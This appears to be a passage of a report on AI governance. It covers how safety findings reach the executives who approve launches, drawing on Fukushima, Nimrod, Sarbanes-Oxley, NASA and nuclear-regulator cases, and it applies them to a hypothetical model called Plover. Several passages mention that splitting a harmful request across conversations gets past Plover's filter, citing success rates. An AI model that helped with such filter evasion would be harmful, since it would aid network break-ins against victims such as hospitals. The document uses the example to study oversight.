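Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore, even where none had been recorded. TEPCO had this possibility modelled in early 2008, and the calculation gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant.

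TEPCO's engineers presented the estimate in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumptions behind it before the company committed to new defences. One of the engineers later testified that he had expected TEPCO to go ahead with the defences.

Muto had some grounds for requesting a study, because seismologists disagreed about the 2002 warning and a sea wall would have been slow and expensive to build. But the plant kept running for more than two and a half years without significant new protection against a tsunami of that size. Papers for an internal meeting in September 2008, which came out in later court proceedings, described tsunami measures as unavoidable. They also included an instruction to collect the copies afterwards and keep the subject out of the minutes. This suggests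 that some staff took the estimate seriously and did not want it to circulate, though it does not prove that Muto's request was insincere.

Other people were told less than Muto. At a February 2009 meeting attended by the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, the head of the nuclear equipment department mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of around 14 metres was possible. A listener could easily have missed that TEPCO had its own calculation. Later that year, the company gave the nuclear regulator a lower estimate of roughly 9 metres, based on an earthquake in the year 869. It did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

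Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. Three reactors melted down, and the disaster displaced more than 160,000 people at one point, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*.

A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made, and that TEPCO and the regulator had failed to take precautions against a danger they could have foreseen. The courts have mostly disagreed that the danger was foreseeable. In criminal proceedings that ended in 2025, they acquitted Muto and another executive, Ichiro Takekuro. The lower courts had also acquitted Katsumata, who died before the final ruling.

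Shareholders at first did better in a civil case, in which the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen. The judges found it defensible to ask for a study, but not to leave the plant without interim measures, such as making important rooms watertight. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025 because it found that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. Separately, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable. TEPCO still has to compensate evacuees, but under Japanese law a nuclear operator owes compensation even if it was not at fault.

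These rulings concern whether the executives or the state had a legal duty to prevent the disaster, not whether the regulator should have received the estimate in 2008. The regulator could not assess how reliable the 15.7-metre figure was while TEPCO kept it to itself. Sharing it might still have made no difference. In one of the evacuees' cases that TRT World describes, a judge found that a sea wall based on the estimates of the time would not have stopped the flooding. Watertight rooms might have worked better, but the regulator would have had to think of ordering them.

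Unlike the ministers who approved Robodebt, Muto had the estimate and the authority to act on it, so the main failure was in getting the estimate from the company to its regulator. An AI company could repeat this pattern if its chief executive responded to an alarming result by commissioning more research, while the board or an outside evaluator heard nothing until that research was complete. Larkfield could avoid this by reporting the provisional result at once and restricting Plover to vetted customers until the new study was ready.

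### Why outsiders would struggle to detect a case in AI

In the OpenAI disputes that have become public, Murati testified about a review that nearly didn't take place, and the two employees' warning about monitoring reached executives, who answered it. Neither episode establishes that anyone kept a finished assessment from the person who approved a deployment.

To prove that someone withheld a finished assessment, an outsider would need to know three things that even a frank system card does not help establish: that the assessment existed before the launch, that the person holding it understood its importance, and that the executive didn't have it.

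People inside the company might not notice either. The chief executive cannot complain that a study is missing if he has never heard of it. When the tester sees Plover launch anyway, she may assume that he read her finding and overruled it, which he was entitled to do. Each has half of the evidence and little reason to ask the other about it. Larkfield could deal with this with little effort by sending the assessors the paper on which the chief executive based his decision, so they could check whether it included their finding.

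Robodebt shows how hard it can be for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had thousands of documents from the earlier Royal Commission, could compel people to testify, and heard 39 witnesses over 35 days. Eleven years after the Cabinet decision, the two commissions still disagreed about who had known what. Journalists and researchers who study AI companies have no such powers.

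### Privilege, privacy and security

Of the reasons for restricting an assessment, legal privilege can most easily become an excuse. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege could cover what employees told their company's lawyers so that the lawyers could advise the company. The client is the company, and the chief executive acts for it, so Larkfield's lawyers could normally show him a privileged study of Plover without losing the privilege, particularly when he needs it for a decision on which they are advising.

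Sharing an assessment widely is riskier. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report. The bank had claimed a related protection, which covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway, and noted that it had shared this one with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A lawyer who has read that decision will sensibly want fewer copies, but the chief executive can still receive one.

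The decision also means that Larkfield can't make a routine safety assessment confidential just by addressing it to a lawyer. Some companies respond by commissioning two reports, one for the lawyers and one for the business. Target did so after its own data breach, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material. For a launch, the danger is that the frank analysis goes into the lawyers' report and the chief executive receives only the business report.

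Privacy can justify removing details from an assessment, but hardly ever justifies removing a finding. An assessment might quote customers' conversations with Plover or identify an employee who raised a concern in confidence. The chief executive can judge the risk without the customers' names, and usually without the employee's. If she works in a team of four, he may still guess who she is, so she should have a say in how the summary describes her concern, but the company can't withhold the danger from him to protect her.

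Security is a stronger reason to withhold an assessment. A study of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous instructions, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. But the executive only needs to know how far the model got, how confident the testers are and what the safeguards failed to stop. If he doubts what he is told, he can read the rest in a secure room.

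An assessment is difficult to pass on when it draws on classified information, for example because a government agency has tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The chief executive may have no right to see the results, just as NASA's managers lacked the clearance to know what the military could photograph. The agency may be able to share an unclassified conclusion, such as that the model should not go on sale without a particular safeguard. If it can't, the company needs to give the decision to an executive with the necessary clearance, or wait until the chief executive has it.

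## Documented sign-off and what a signature achieves

Larkfield's product manager can keep the study of split requests from the chief executive only because Plover can launch without it. If the company's software blocked every release until the chief executive signed a page naming the version of the assessment he had seen, the product manager would have to send him an assessment. If the product manager sent an old version, its number would appear on the page, and the safety team could see that the chief executive had decided without their latest finding.

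Sign-off should in this way ensure that the safety assessment reaches the chief executive. It should also fix responsibility, since someone who has accepted a risk by name can't easily attribute the decision to a committee later. The signed document should give colleagues, investigators and courts a record they can check. But Plover will be no safer if the chief executive signs without reading the assessment.

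### What the record should contain

The words "approved for release" above a signature would fix responsibility and do little else. A more useful record contains at least six things.

- The assessment the signatory saw, with its version number. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether he had the study of split requests in front of him.
- The dates on which the authors finished the assessment, the signatory received it and he signed. They show how long he had to read it.
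- Dissenting views, in the dissenters' own words, or a statement that the reviewers had none. A blank space could mean that nobody disagreed or that nobody asked.
- The residual risk he accepts, with the important figures. He should write this part himself, because he can sign a sentence that somebody else drafted without understanding it.
- The conditions, including who may use the model, what must happen before the release and what would end the approval.
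- His name. "Leadership" and "the launch committee" are not names.

A sentence or two giving the executive's reasons is also useful, because it lets a reader tell whether the executive weighed the risk or ignored it.

### Launching nuclear material into space

Some American spacecraft use plutonium for heat and electricity, and a launch accident could expose people to radiation. The government has had a special approval process for these launches since 1977, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* The White House set out the current rules in National Security Presidential Memorandum-20 (NSPM-20), *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, in August 2019. The rules divide launches into three tiers, and the tier determines who can authorise a government mission.

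| Tier | Launches it covers | Who authorises a government launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference amount, called the A2 value | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More material than that; or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident exposing someone to 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an independent review |
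| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident exposing someone to more than 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The President, though the director of the White House science office can authorise non-defence missions |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. International transport rules set an A2 value for each radioactive material. For plutonium-238, the usual fuel, 100,000 times the A2 value is about 160 grams. NASA's Perseverance rover carried nearly 5 kilograms of plutonium dioxide, so a similar mission would fall into at least Tier II.

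For a Tier II or III government mission, the assessment reaches the official in four steps.

1. The sponsoring agency has a safety analysis report prepared, with technical peer review.
2. The report must include a concise summary of the main risks. It should give the likelihood that an accident would expose any member of the public to more than 5 rem, the number of people who might receive such a dose, and comparisons with familiar levels of radiation.
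3. An interagency board reviews the analysis and looks for gaps. It starts soon after the mission's conceptual design, while there is still time to fix them, and reports its findings to the head of the agency.
4. The head of the agency considers the analysis and the review. In Tier II, he or she then decides. In Tier III, he or she decides whether to request authorisation from the White House.

AIP explains that the government used to assemble a new panel for each mission, but the board has been a standing body since NSPM-20. A standing board can remember what went wrong on earlier missions.

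The thresholds are well chosen because they send some launches to the White House even when they meet the memorandum's safety guidelines. Under those guidelines, the chance of an accident exposing someone to more than 25 rem should not exceed 1 in 100,000, but a launch enters Tier III when that chance reaches 1 in 1,000,000. A mission with a chance of 1 in 500,000 would therefore carry a fifth of the risk the guidelines allow and still need White House approval. If only missions that failed the guidelines went to the White House, whoever calculated the risk would in effect make most of the decisions.

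The calculation still matters, because an analysis that underestimates the risk can also send the decision to a less senior official. NSPM-20 limits this problem by assigning some launches to a tier based on their fuel, which is harder to get wrong than a probability. It is weaker on records, because the head of the agency must consider the board's findings but doesn't have to write down the reasons for disagreeing with them.

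### Accepting the risk of AI in federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for the US government's own use of AI. It requires a signature for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The signature requirement doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

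1. An official decides whether the use is high-impact. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are, and an official who disagrees must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.
2. The agency tests the system and writes an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public.
3. Somebody in the agency who had no part in the development reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments become part of it, and the person accepting the risk must receive them when making the decision.
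4. That person signs.

The third step is particularly good because a manager can't satisfy it by leaving the comments in a shared folder. The Internal Revenue Service's policy goes a little further, requiring staff to record the name of the official who approved each AI use and the approval date in a central inventory (IRS, 2026).

OMB's approach to seniority is nearly the opposite of NSPM-20's. OMB tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably those accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the aim was to avoid creating new layers of approval. Such an official probably knows the system better than the agency head and can decide faster, but also wants the project to succeed. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be letting the product manager sign for Plover.

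Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses. NASA told reporters that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them.

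Reclassification may be correct, since many uses of an office assistant are harmless, but it is also the easiest way to avoid a signature. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants unlikely to be high-impact, a classification that rejected applicants might dispute.

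*TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact AI uses at the IRS and found that two had no documented impact assessment. The other three had assessments written under older guidance. Staff said they had checked their data, but four of the five uses had no record of the tests. The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026. Until it does, an official who signed off on either of the two uses without an assessment could not have been accepting a documented risk.

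Chief AI officers can also waive requirements if compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. They can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer broader power to waive the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." The new power does not extend to government-wide policy, so it should not affect OMB's signature requirement. That requirement still appears to be in force, since the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for M-25-21 in July 2026, and Homeland Security's revised policy still refers to it, according to MeriTalk's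 *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

### Certifying a company's accounts

The best-known compulsory signature in business comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. They certify that:

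- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that other people in the company make important information known to them, and have recently evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls.

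The third statement is the most relevant to AI. An executive who has signed it can still claim he didn't know about a particular fraud, but he can't easily claim that nobody was responsible for telling him. If Larkfield's chief executive had to certify that he had set up a way for safety findings to reach him, he would have a reason to check whether one existed.

Section 906 of the same act requires a similar certification and adds criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

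The first big test was HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, its finance chief in 2002, testified that he had at first refused to certify the accounts. He then signed, and reported the fraud to prosecutors the following March. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification. His signature showed that he had vouched for the accounts, but the criminal case still depended on what he knew. He said that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a civil case found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

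### What studies of the certifications found

The effect of section 302 is difficult to measure because so much else changed in 2002. The same act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to report on their internal controls, and the scandals had frightened executives anyway.

To get around this, some economists studied an earlier event. In June 2002, before the act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found no noticeable reaction in share prices. Beverly Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when they certified. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from an executive's oath. Both studies measured how investors reacted to the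 signatures, so they don't show whether executives had become more careful.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) came closer to measuring behaviour. Companies can make their profits look better by adjusting estimates in the accounts, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, such as by cutting research to reach a quarterly target. Cohen and his colleagues found that after the act, companies adjusted estimates less and changed the business more. This makes sense if executives worried about certifying doubtful estimates, because a company that cuts its research can still report its profits accurately. The study can't separate the effect of the signature from that of the rest of the act, but it suggests AI companies should watch for the possibility that an executive who must certify an assessment's accuracy might ask for a narrower assessment.

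### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later its crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar but could not reach it, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed.

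The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before, which should have identified this danger. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Ministry of Defence asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in 2009. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's verdict that the safety case was a "lamentable job".

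BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the reports. They needed acceptance from the customer, a project team at the ministry. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

At a meeting that began in late August 2004, BAE presented the work as finished. According to the review, BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, often with a vague recommendation for further work, and about 30 per cent unclassified. The review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose this at the meeting. QinetiQ's representative had not been properly briefed and asked no probing questions. QinetiQ later supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE's reports.

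The ministry's team did little better. According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the team gave the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision and failed to read the reports carefully before signing them off. The team then dealt with the open hazards itself and classified the risk of fire from the hot pipe as tolerable.

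Finding that risk would have taken an engineer who knew the aircraft, but anyone who skimmed the safety case could have seen that much of the work was unfinished, which was reason enough not to sign. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed. Each approval may also have made the next one easier. The independent adviser's support could reassure the project team, who couldn't tell from a signature that the adviser hadn't read the reports.

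Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He also found that safety cases were often too long, written only for compliance and left as "shelf-ware". He wanted to rename them "risk cases", presumably because someone writing a case for safety already knows what it should conclude.

### Duty holders

The ministry had plenty of signatures before the accident, but responsibility for the aircraft's safety was spread over so many people and committees that nobody clearly held it. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which introduced a system of duty holders.

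A duty holder is a named officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. There are three levels of duty holder, usually the commander of a station or force, a more senior operational commander, and the head of the service. Each must make sure the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A duty holder who can't do this must restrict or stop the flying, or refer the risk to the next level.

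The referral distinguishes this from signing a form. Suppose a station commander learns that his aircraft need new fuel seals he can't afford. Under the old arrangements, he might have signed an assessment calling the leaks tolerable because he had no other choice. Now he can tell a named superior with a bigger budget that he does not accept the risk. The superior then has to pay for the seals, stop the flights or accept the risk personally.

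It is hard to say how much safer the system has made military flying. Serious accidents were already rare, so a few years with fewer of them could be luck. In 2014 the RAF stopped flying its air cadets' gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy, and many stayed on the ground for years. The system should encourage unpopular decisions like this one, but the RAF might have grounded the gliders without it.

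### Does signing make people more honest?

For several years, moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top seemed to make people more honest. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published three experiments on forms that people sign to declare that their answers are true. They reported that people cheated less if they signed before answering than if they signed afterwards. In the largest experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10 per cent more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which would have raised their premiums. Government agencies began to move the signature on their forms.

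In 2020 the same five researchers, working with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that six replications with almost 5,800 participants had found no benefit from signing first. The next year, the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. Among other oddities, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, but none had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021. Gino and Ariely have denied fabricating data.

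An AI company therefore has no good reason to expect a benefit from moving the signature to the top of the page. But the failed replications tested where people sign, so they don't show that signing is useless. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath at all, in a game in which more than 21,000 people could cheat on their taxes. Ten of the oaths increased honest payments by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points and the other eleven had no clear effect, so the wording evidently matters. However, the players were anonymous, had little money at stake and knew their own income, whereas an executive may sign a false statement about a model without knowing it is false.

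Research on accountability is closer to his situation. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they have done. Larkfield's chief executive should therefore see the blank sign-off page, and know who will question him about it, when the safety team starts its work. If he first sees the page at the launch meeting, he will probably use it to justify a decision he has already made.

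### Signatures as routine

Nimrod illustrates the objection that people stop thinking about what they sign often. The problem gets worse with volume. If one official at Veterans Affairs had to accept the risk of all 90 high-impact AI uses, spending two hours on each would take 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, and the official would be tempted to sign them in batches.

One reply is that companies should ask for fewer signatures. Larkfield's chief executive could sign only for new models and for changes that the head of safety considers serious, and the head of safety could sign for the rest. NSPM-20 works this way, since most launches don't need the President's approval. OMB also encourages agencies to combine approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

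Companies can also make the page harder to sign absent-mindedly by having the executive describe the risk in two sentences of his own instead of ticking "I have considered the risks". He can't write them himself unless he has some idea what the risk is. An assistant or an AI system could write them for him, so the head of safety might ask him about them in person. Even then, he may not think hard about the answer, so a company could check occasionally by asking executives, a month after a launch, what risk they had accepted.

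Even a routine signature has some value after an accident. Signatures let Haddon-Cave establish who had approved the Nimrod safety case and ask them whether they had read it. This came too late to help the crew of XV230, but it helped show the ministry what to change.

### Signatures and blame

Senior people may also arrange for somebody else to sign. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many chief executives asked their divisional managers to sign similar certificates before signing their own. This can be useful, because a manager who has to certify her division's figures may report a problem she would otherwise have kept quiet about. But if the figures turn out to be wrong, the chief executive can also use the certificates as evidence that other people misled him.

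Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave's review named and criticised ten individuals. They included the fairly junior official who had managed the safety case and two four-star officers, criticised over cuts and reorganisation that had distracted people from safety. An inquiry that looked only at signatures might have stopped at the junior official, because signatures show who approved a document but not who set the budget or the deadline.

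The best protection is a rule that whoever signs must have the power to refuse and the money to fix the problem. The military's duty holders can refer a risk upwards when they lack either. OMB's ban on delegating waivers protects junior staff in a similar way, as does section 302, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign. OpenAI's framework offers less protection because it lets the chief executive designate somebody else to decide.

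Testers need a different kind of protection. The head of safety should sign to confirm that the assessment accurately reports her team's findings, since she knows them best, but she shouldn't sign to accept the risk. If she did, the product manager could tell the chief executive that the safety team had approved the launch, and after a break-in people would ask her why she had approved it.

### A sign-off for Plover

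Larkfield's page for the limited release of Plover might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | I approve the release of Plover 1.0 to 300 customers whose identities we have checked. I do not approve a public release. |
| Assessment | *Plover and network break-ins*, version 3, 40 pages, finished on 2 March. |
| What I read | I received it on 3 March. I read the summary and pages 21 to 26, on repeated attempts, and telephoned the head of safety about them. I did not read the rest. |
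| Risk I accept | A customer who keeps trying will probably get help with a break-in. Fifty attempts would give about an 87 per cent chance, and we don't know how soon we would notice. The victim could be a hospital. |
| Dissent | A tester writes: "Nobody has tried spreading a request over several conversations. I expect this to work. I could test it in two days." No other reviewer disagreed with the conclusions. |
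| Reasons | These customers need Plover to repair flaws in their own software. We know who they are and can cut off their access. |
| Before release | The tester runs her test. The safety team measures how long we take to notice fifty attempts. |
| This approval ends | On 10 June, or earlier if we change the model or the filter, if a customer misuses Plover for a break-in, or if more than 10 in 100 split requests succeed. |
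| Copies | The board, the head of safety and the tester. |
| Accuracy of findings | Joan Pell, head of safety, 9 March. |
| Acceptance of risk | Edwin Garrow, chief executive, 10 March. |

Garrow's admission that he did not read the whole assessment makes the record more useful, even if it may look embarrassing. Pell can see which pages he skipped and tell him if one of them matters. If the form had required Garrow to declare that he had read all forty pages, he might have signed a false statement, as busy people do when they accept the terms of a software licence.

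The limit of 10 in 100 still applies after Garrow has signed. Suppose the tester runs her test on 12 March and 31 of her 100 split requests succeed. The approval ends at once, and she doesn't have to persuade anybody to withdraw it. If Garrow still wants to release Plover, he has to sign a new page that records the 31 successes.

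## Reporting lines that bypass the chain of command

Garrow's approval of Plover ends if more than 10 in 100 split requests succeed. In testing 31 did, but someone has to tell Garrow. Suppose the tester reports to Pell, the product manager, who reports to the head of products, who reports to Garrow. If Pell wants another week to "understand the numbers" and the head of products agrees, 300 customers may be using Plover before Garrow hears about the result.

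A separate reporting line gives the tester another way to reach Garrow or the board. It helps most if the people on it have different interests from the managers in the chain of command. Suppose each route loses one unwelcome finding in five. If the losses are unrelated, only one unwelcome finding in 25 will be lost on both routes. But if both routes run through managers whose bonuses depend on Plover's launch date, they will tend to lose the same findings, and in the worst case the second route adds nothing.

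The recipient also has to understand the finding and be able to stop the launch or reach someone who can. Engineers are more likely to understand the finding, but directors are more likely to have the power to act on it, so organisations often use several kinds of separate reporting line.

### Engineers who answer to somebody else

The Columbia investigators found that NASA's shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. They recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and the sole power to waive technical requirements.

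NASA calls its version "technical authority". The engineers, safety specialists and medical staff with this authority work alongside a project, but they get it from the agency's chief engineer, chief of safety and chief medical officer. The project doesn't control their funding. A project manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their formal agreement. If the risk is to human life, the people who will take it, usually astronauts, must also consent.

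If a technical authority refuses, the disagreement goes up both chains of command, one level at a time, and can reach NASA's Administrator. A refusal can therefore delay a launch, but the Administrator can overrule it. While the disagreement is unresolved, the manager may continue the work "at risk" after informing the next level up.

Two technical authorities, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and chief of safety Bryan O'Connor, used this power in June 2006 to oppose a launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. He argued that a delay would put pressure on the later flights needed to finish the International Space Station, and that the crew could shelter there if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not contest the decision further because they accepted that the crew had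 this refuge. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, since even a dangerous flight will usually succeed. But the system did inform him, because he heard the objection and the reasons for it before the launch. NASA also told the public about the objection. The case is weaker evidence of whether a junior engineer would be as willing to object, because Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people in the agency.

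Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent at an AI company, since the officer must approve relevant deployments. The officer also monitors whether the safety policy has enough resources. However, the policy doesn't give the specialists who test the model a budget or chain of command separate from the developers'.

### Dissent on the record

NASA also has a procedure for individual employees who disagree with a decision. They can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write a document together, setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator. A manager will find it harder to misrepresent an objection if the objector has helped to write the document. But some employees would rather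 stay silent than sit down with the manager they think has made a mistake.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two procedures for staff who disagree with its decisions.

1. Before a decision, an employee who worked on a document can refuse to concur with it and explain why in writing. The objection and the managers' response go to the official who has to sign the document. The official can sign anyway.
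2. After a decision, an employee can submit a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues who were not involved, usually three, examines it. The employee can suggest people for one of the places. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal to the commission's top staff official.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the second procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show that the plant would withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The commission rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. People outside his chain of command answered him, but this took more than a year, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

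The commission may well have been right about Diablo Canyon, but the delay would be a serious problem for an AI company that releases a new model every few weeks. Staff also seem to have doubts about the procedures, and some evidently fear using them despite having a formal right to dissent. In 2016 seven of the commission's electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens about a design flaw that affected most American plants. An internal study in 2018 reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed it had harmed their careers.

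The first procedure looks more useful for Larkfield than the second, because the objection reaches Garrow before he signs. Plover's sign-off page already has a box for dissent. Larkfield could add a rule that Garrow must answer anything in the box in writing before the release, and that if he doesn't, the objection goes to a named director.

### Internal audit

Dissent procedures depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to raise it, whereas an internal auditor looks for problems. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett describes a common division of work into three "lines". The first is the people who build and run the product. The second is specialists, such as Pell's safety team, who help them manage the risks and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It is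 independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal auditors because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, risks are hard to assess and a developer may be unable to undo the harm after releasing a model. The auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. They would not normally stop a launch themselves, but would report to the board, which could stop it.

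An auditor could also check whether executives received the findings that assessors sent, which few other people can see. Suppose Larkfield makes 40 releases in a year and a manager withholds an important finding in four of them. If the auditor picks 10 releases at random and compares the assessors' final text with the papers Garrow received, the chance of catching at least one of the four is about 70 per cent. A manager who knows about the checks might hesitate to withhold anything.

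WorldCom's accounting fraud shows why it matters whom an auditor can talk to. In 2002 the company's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began investigating suspicious entries in the accounts. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work. Cooper reported to him, but she could also go to the chair of the board's audit committee, and she did. The company soon fired Sullivan and disclosed that it had misstated $3.8 billion.

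Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the auditors. The last limitation may be the most serious in AI. An accountant can recognise a false entry, but few auditors could tell that testers should have tried splitting a request over several conversations. Auditors are therefore better at checking whether a finding reached the right person than whether it was correct.

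### Reports from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's staff can choose who receives their reports of suspected breaches of the safety policy. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one of the recipients must be a director. Anthropic expanded these channels in early 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The policy doesn't provide for a director to receive complaints about the chief executive, so his subordinates might have to investigate him.

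Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on these reports, including those it could not substantiate. This is a good rule, because an investigator can't keep a report from the board by finding nothing wrong. But filing a report doesn't delay a launch, and a report filed on 5 January about a launch on 12 January might first appear in an update at the end of March. The board hears sooner only if the company substantiates the report and decides that it involves a material safety risk.

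The bigger limitation is what staff can report. If Larkfield had the same rules, the tester could complain that Garrow had launched Plover without the required approval. But if he had followed every step and accepted a risk she thought far too high, there might be no breach to report.

Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all regular-clearance staff, partly so that they can object if the public version omits something important. If each of the 200 independently had a 1 in 200 chance of noticing and reporting a particular omission, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so. In practice the chance may be lower, because each may assume that a colleague has already spoken up. They also see the final version after the executives have approved it, so they are better placed to correct the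 record than to influence the decision.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets staff report possible violations of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The summary gives them less than Anthropic's 200 readers receive, and an employee has to know that there is something worth asking about. Both companies' channels are voluntary, but California law now also protects AI whistleblowers.

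Staff also need to know what they may tell outsiders. After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its rules for working with outsiders while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, OpenAI would lose little by agreeing.

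### Boards and trustees

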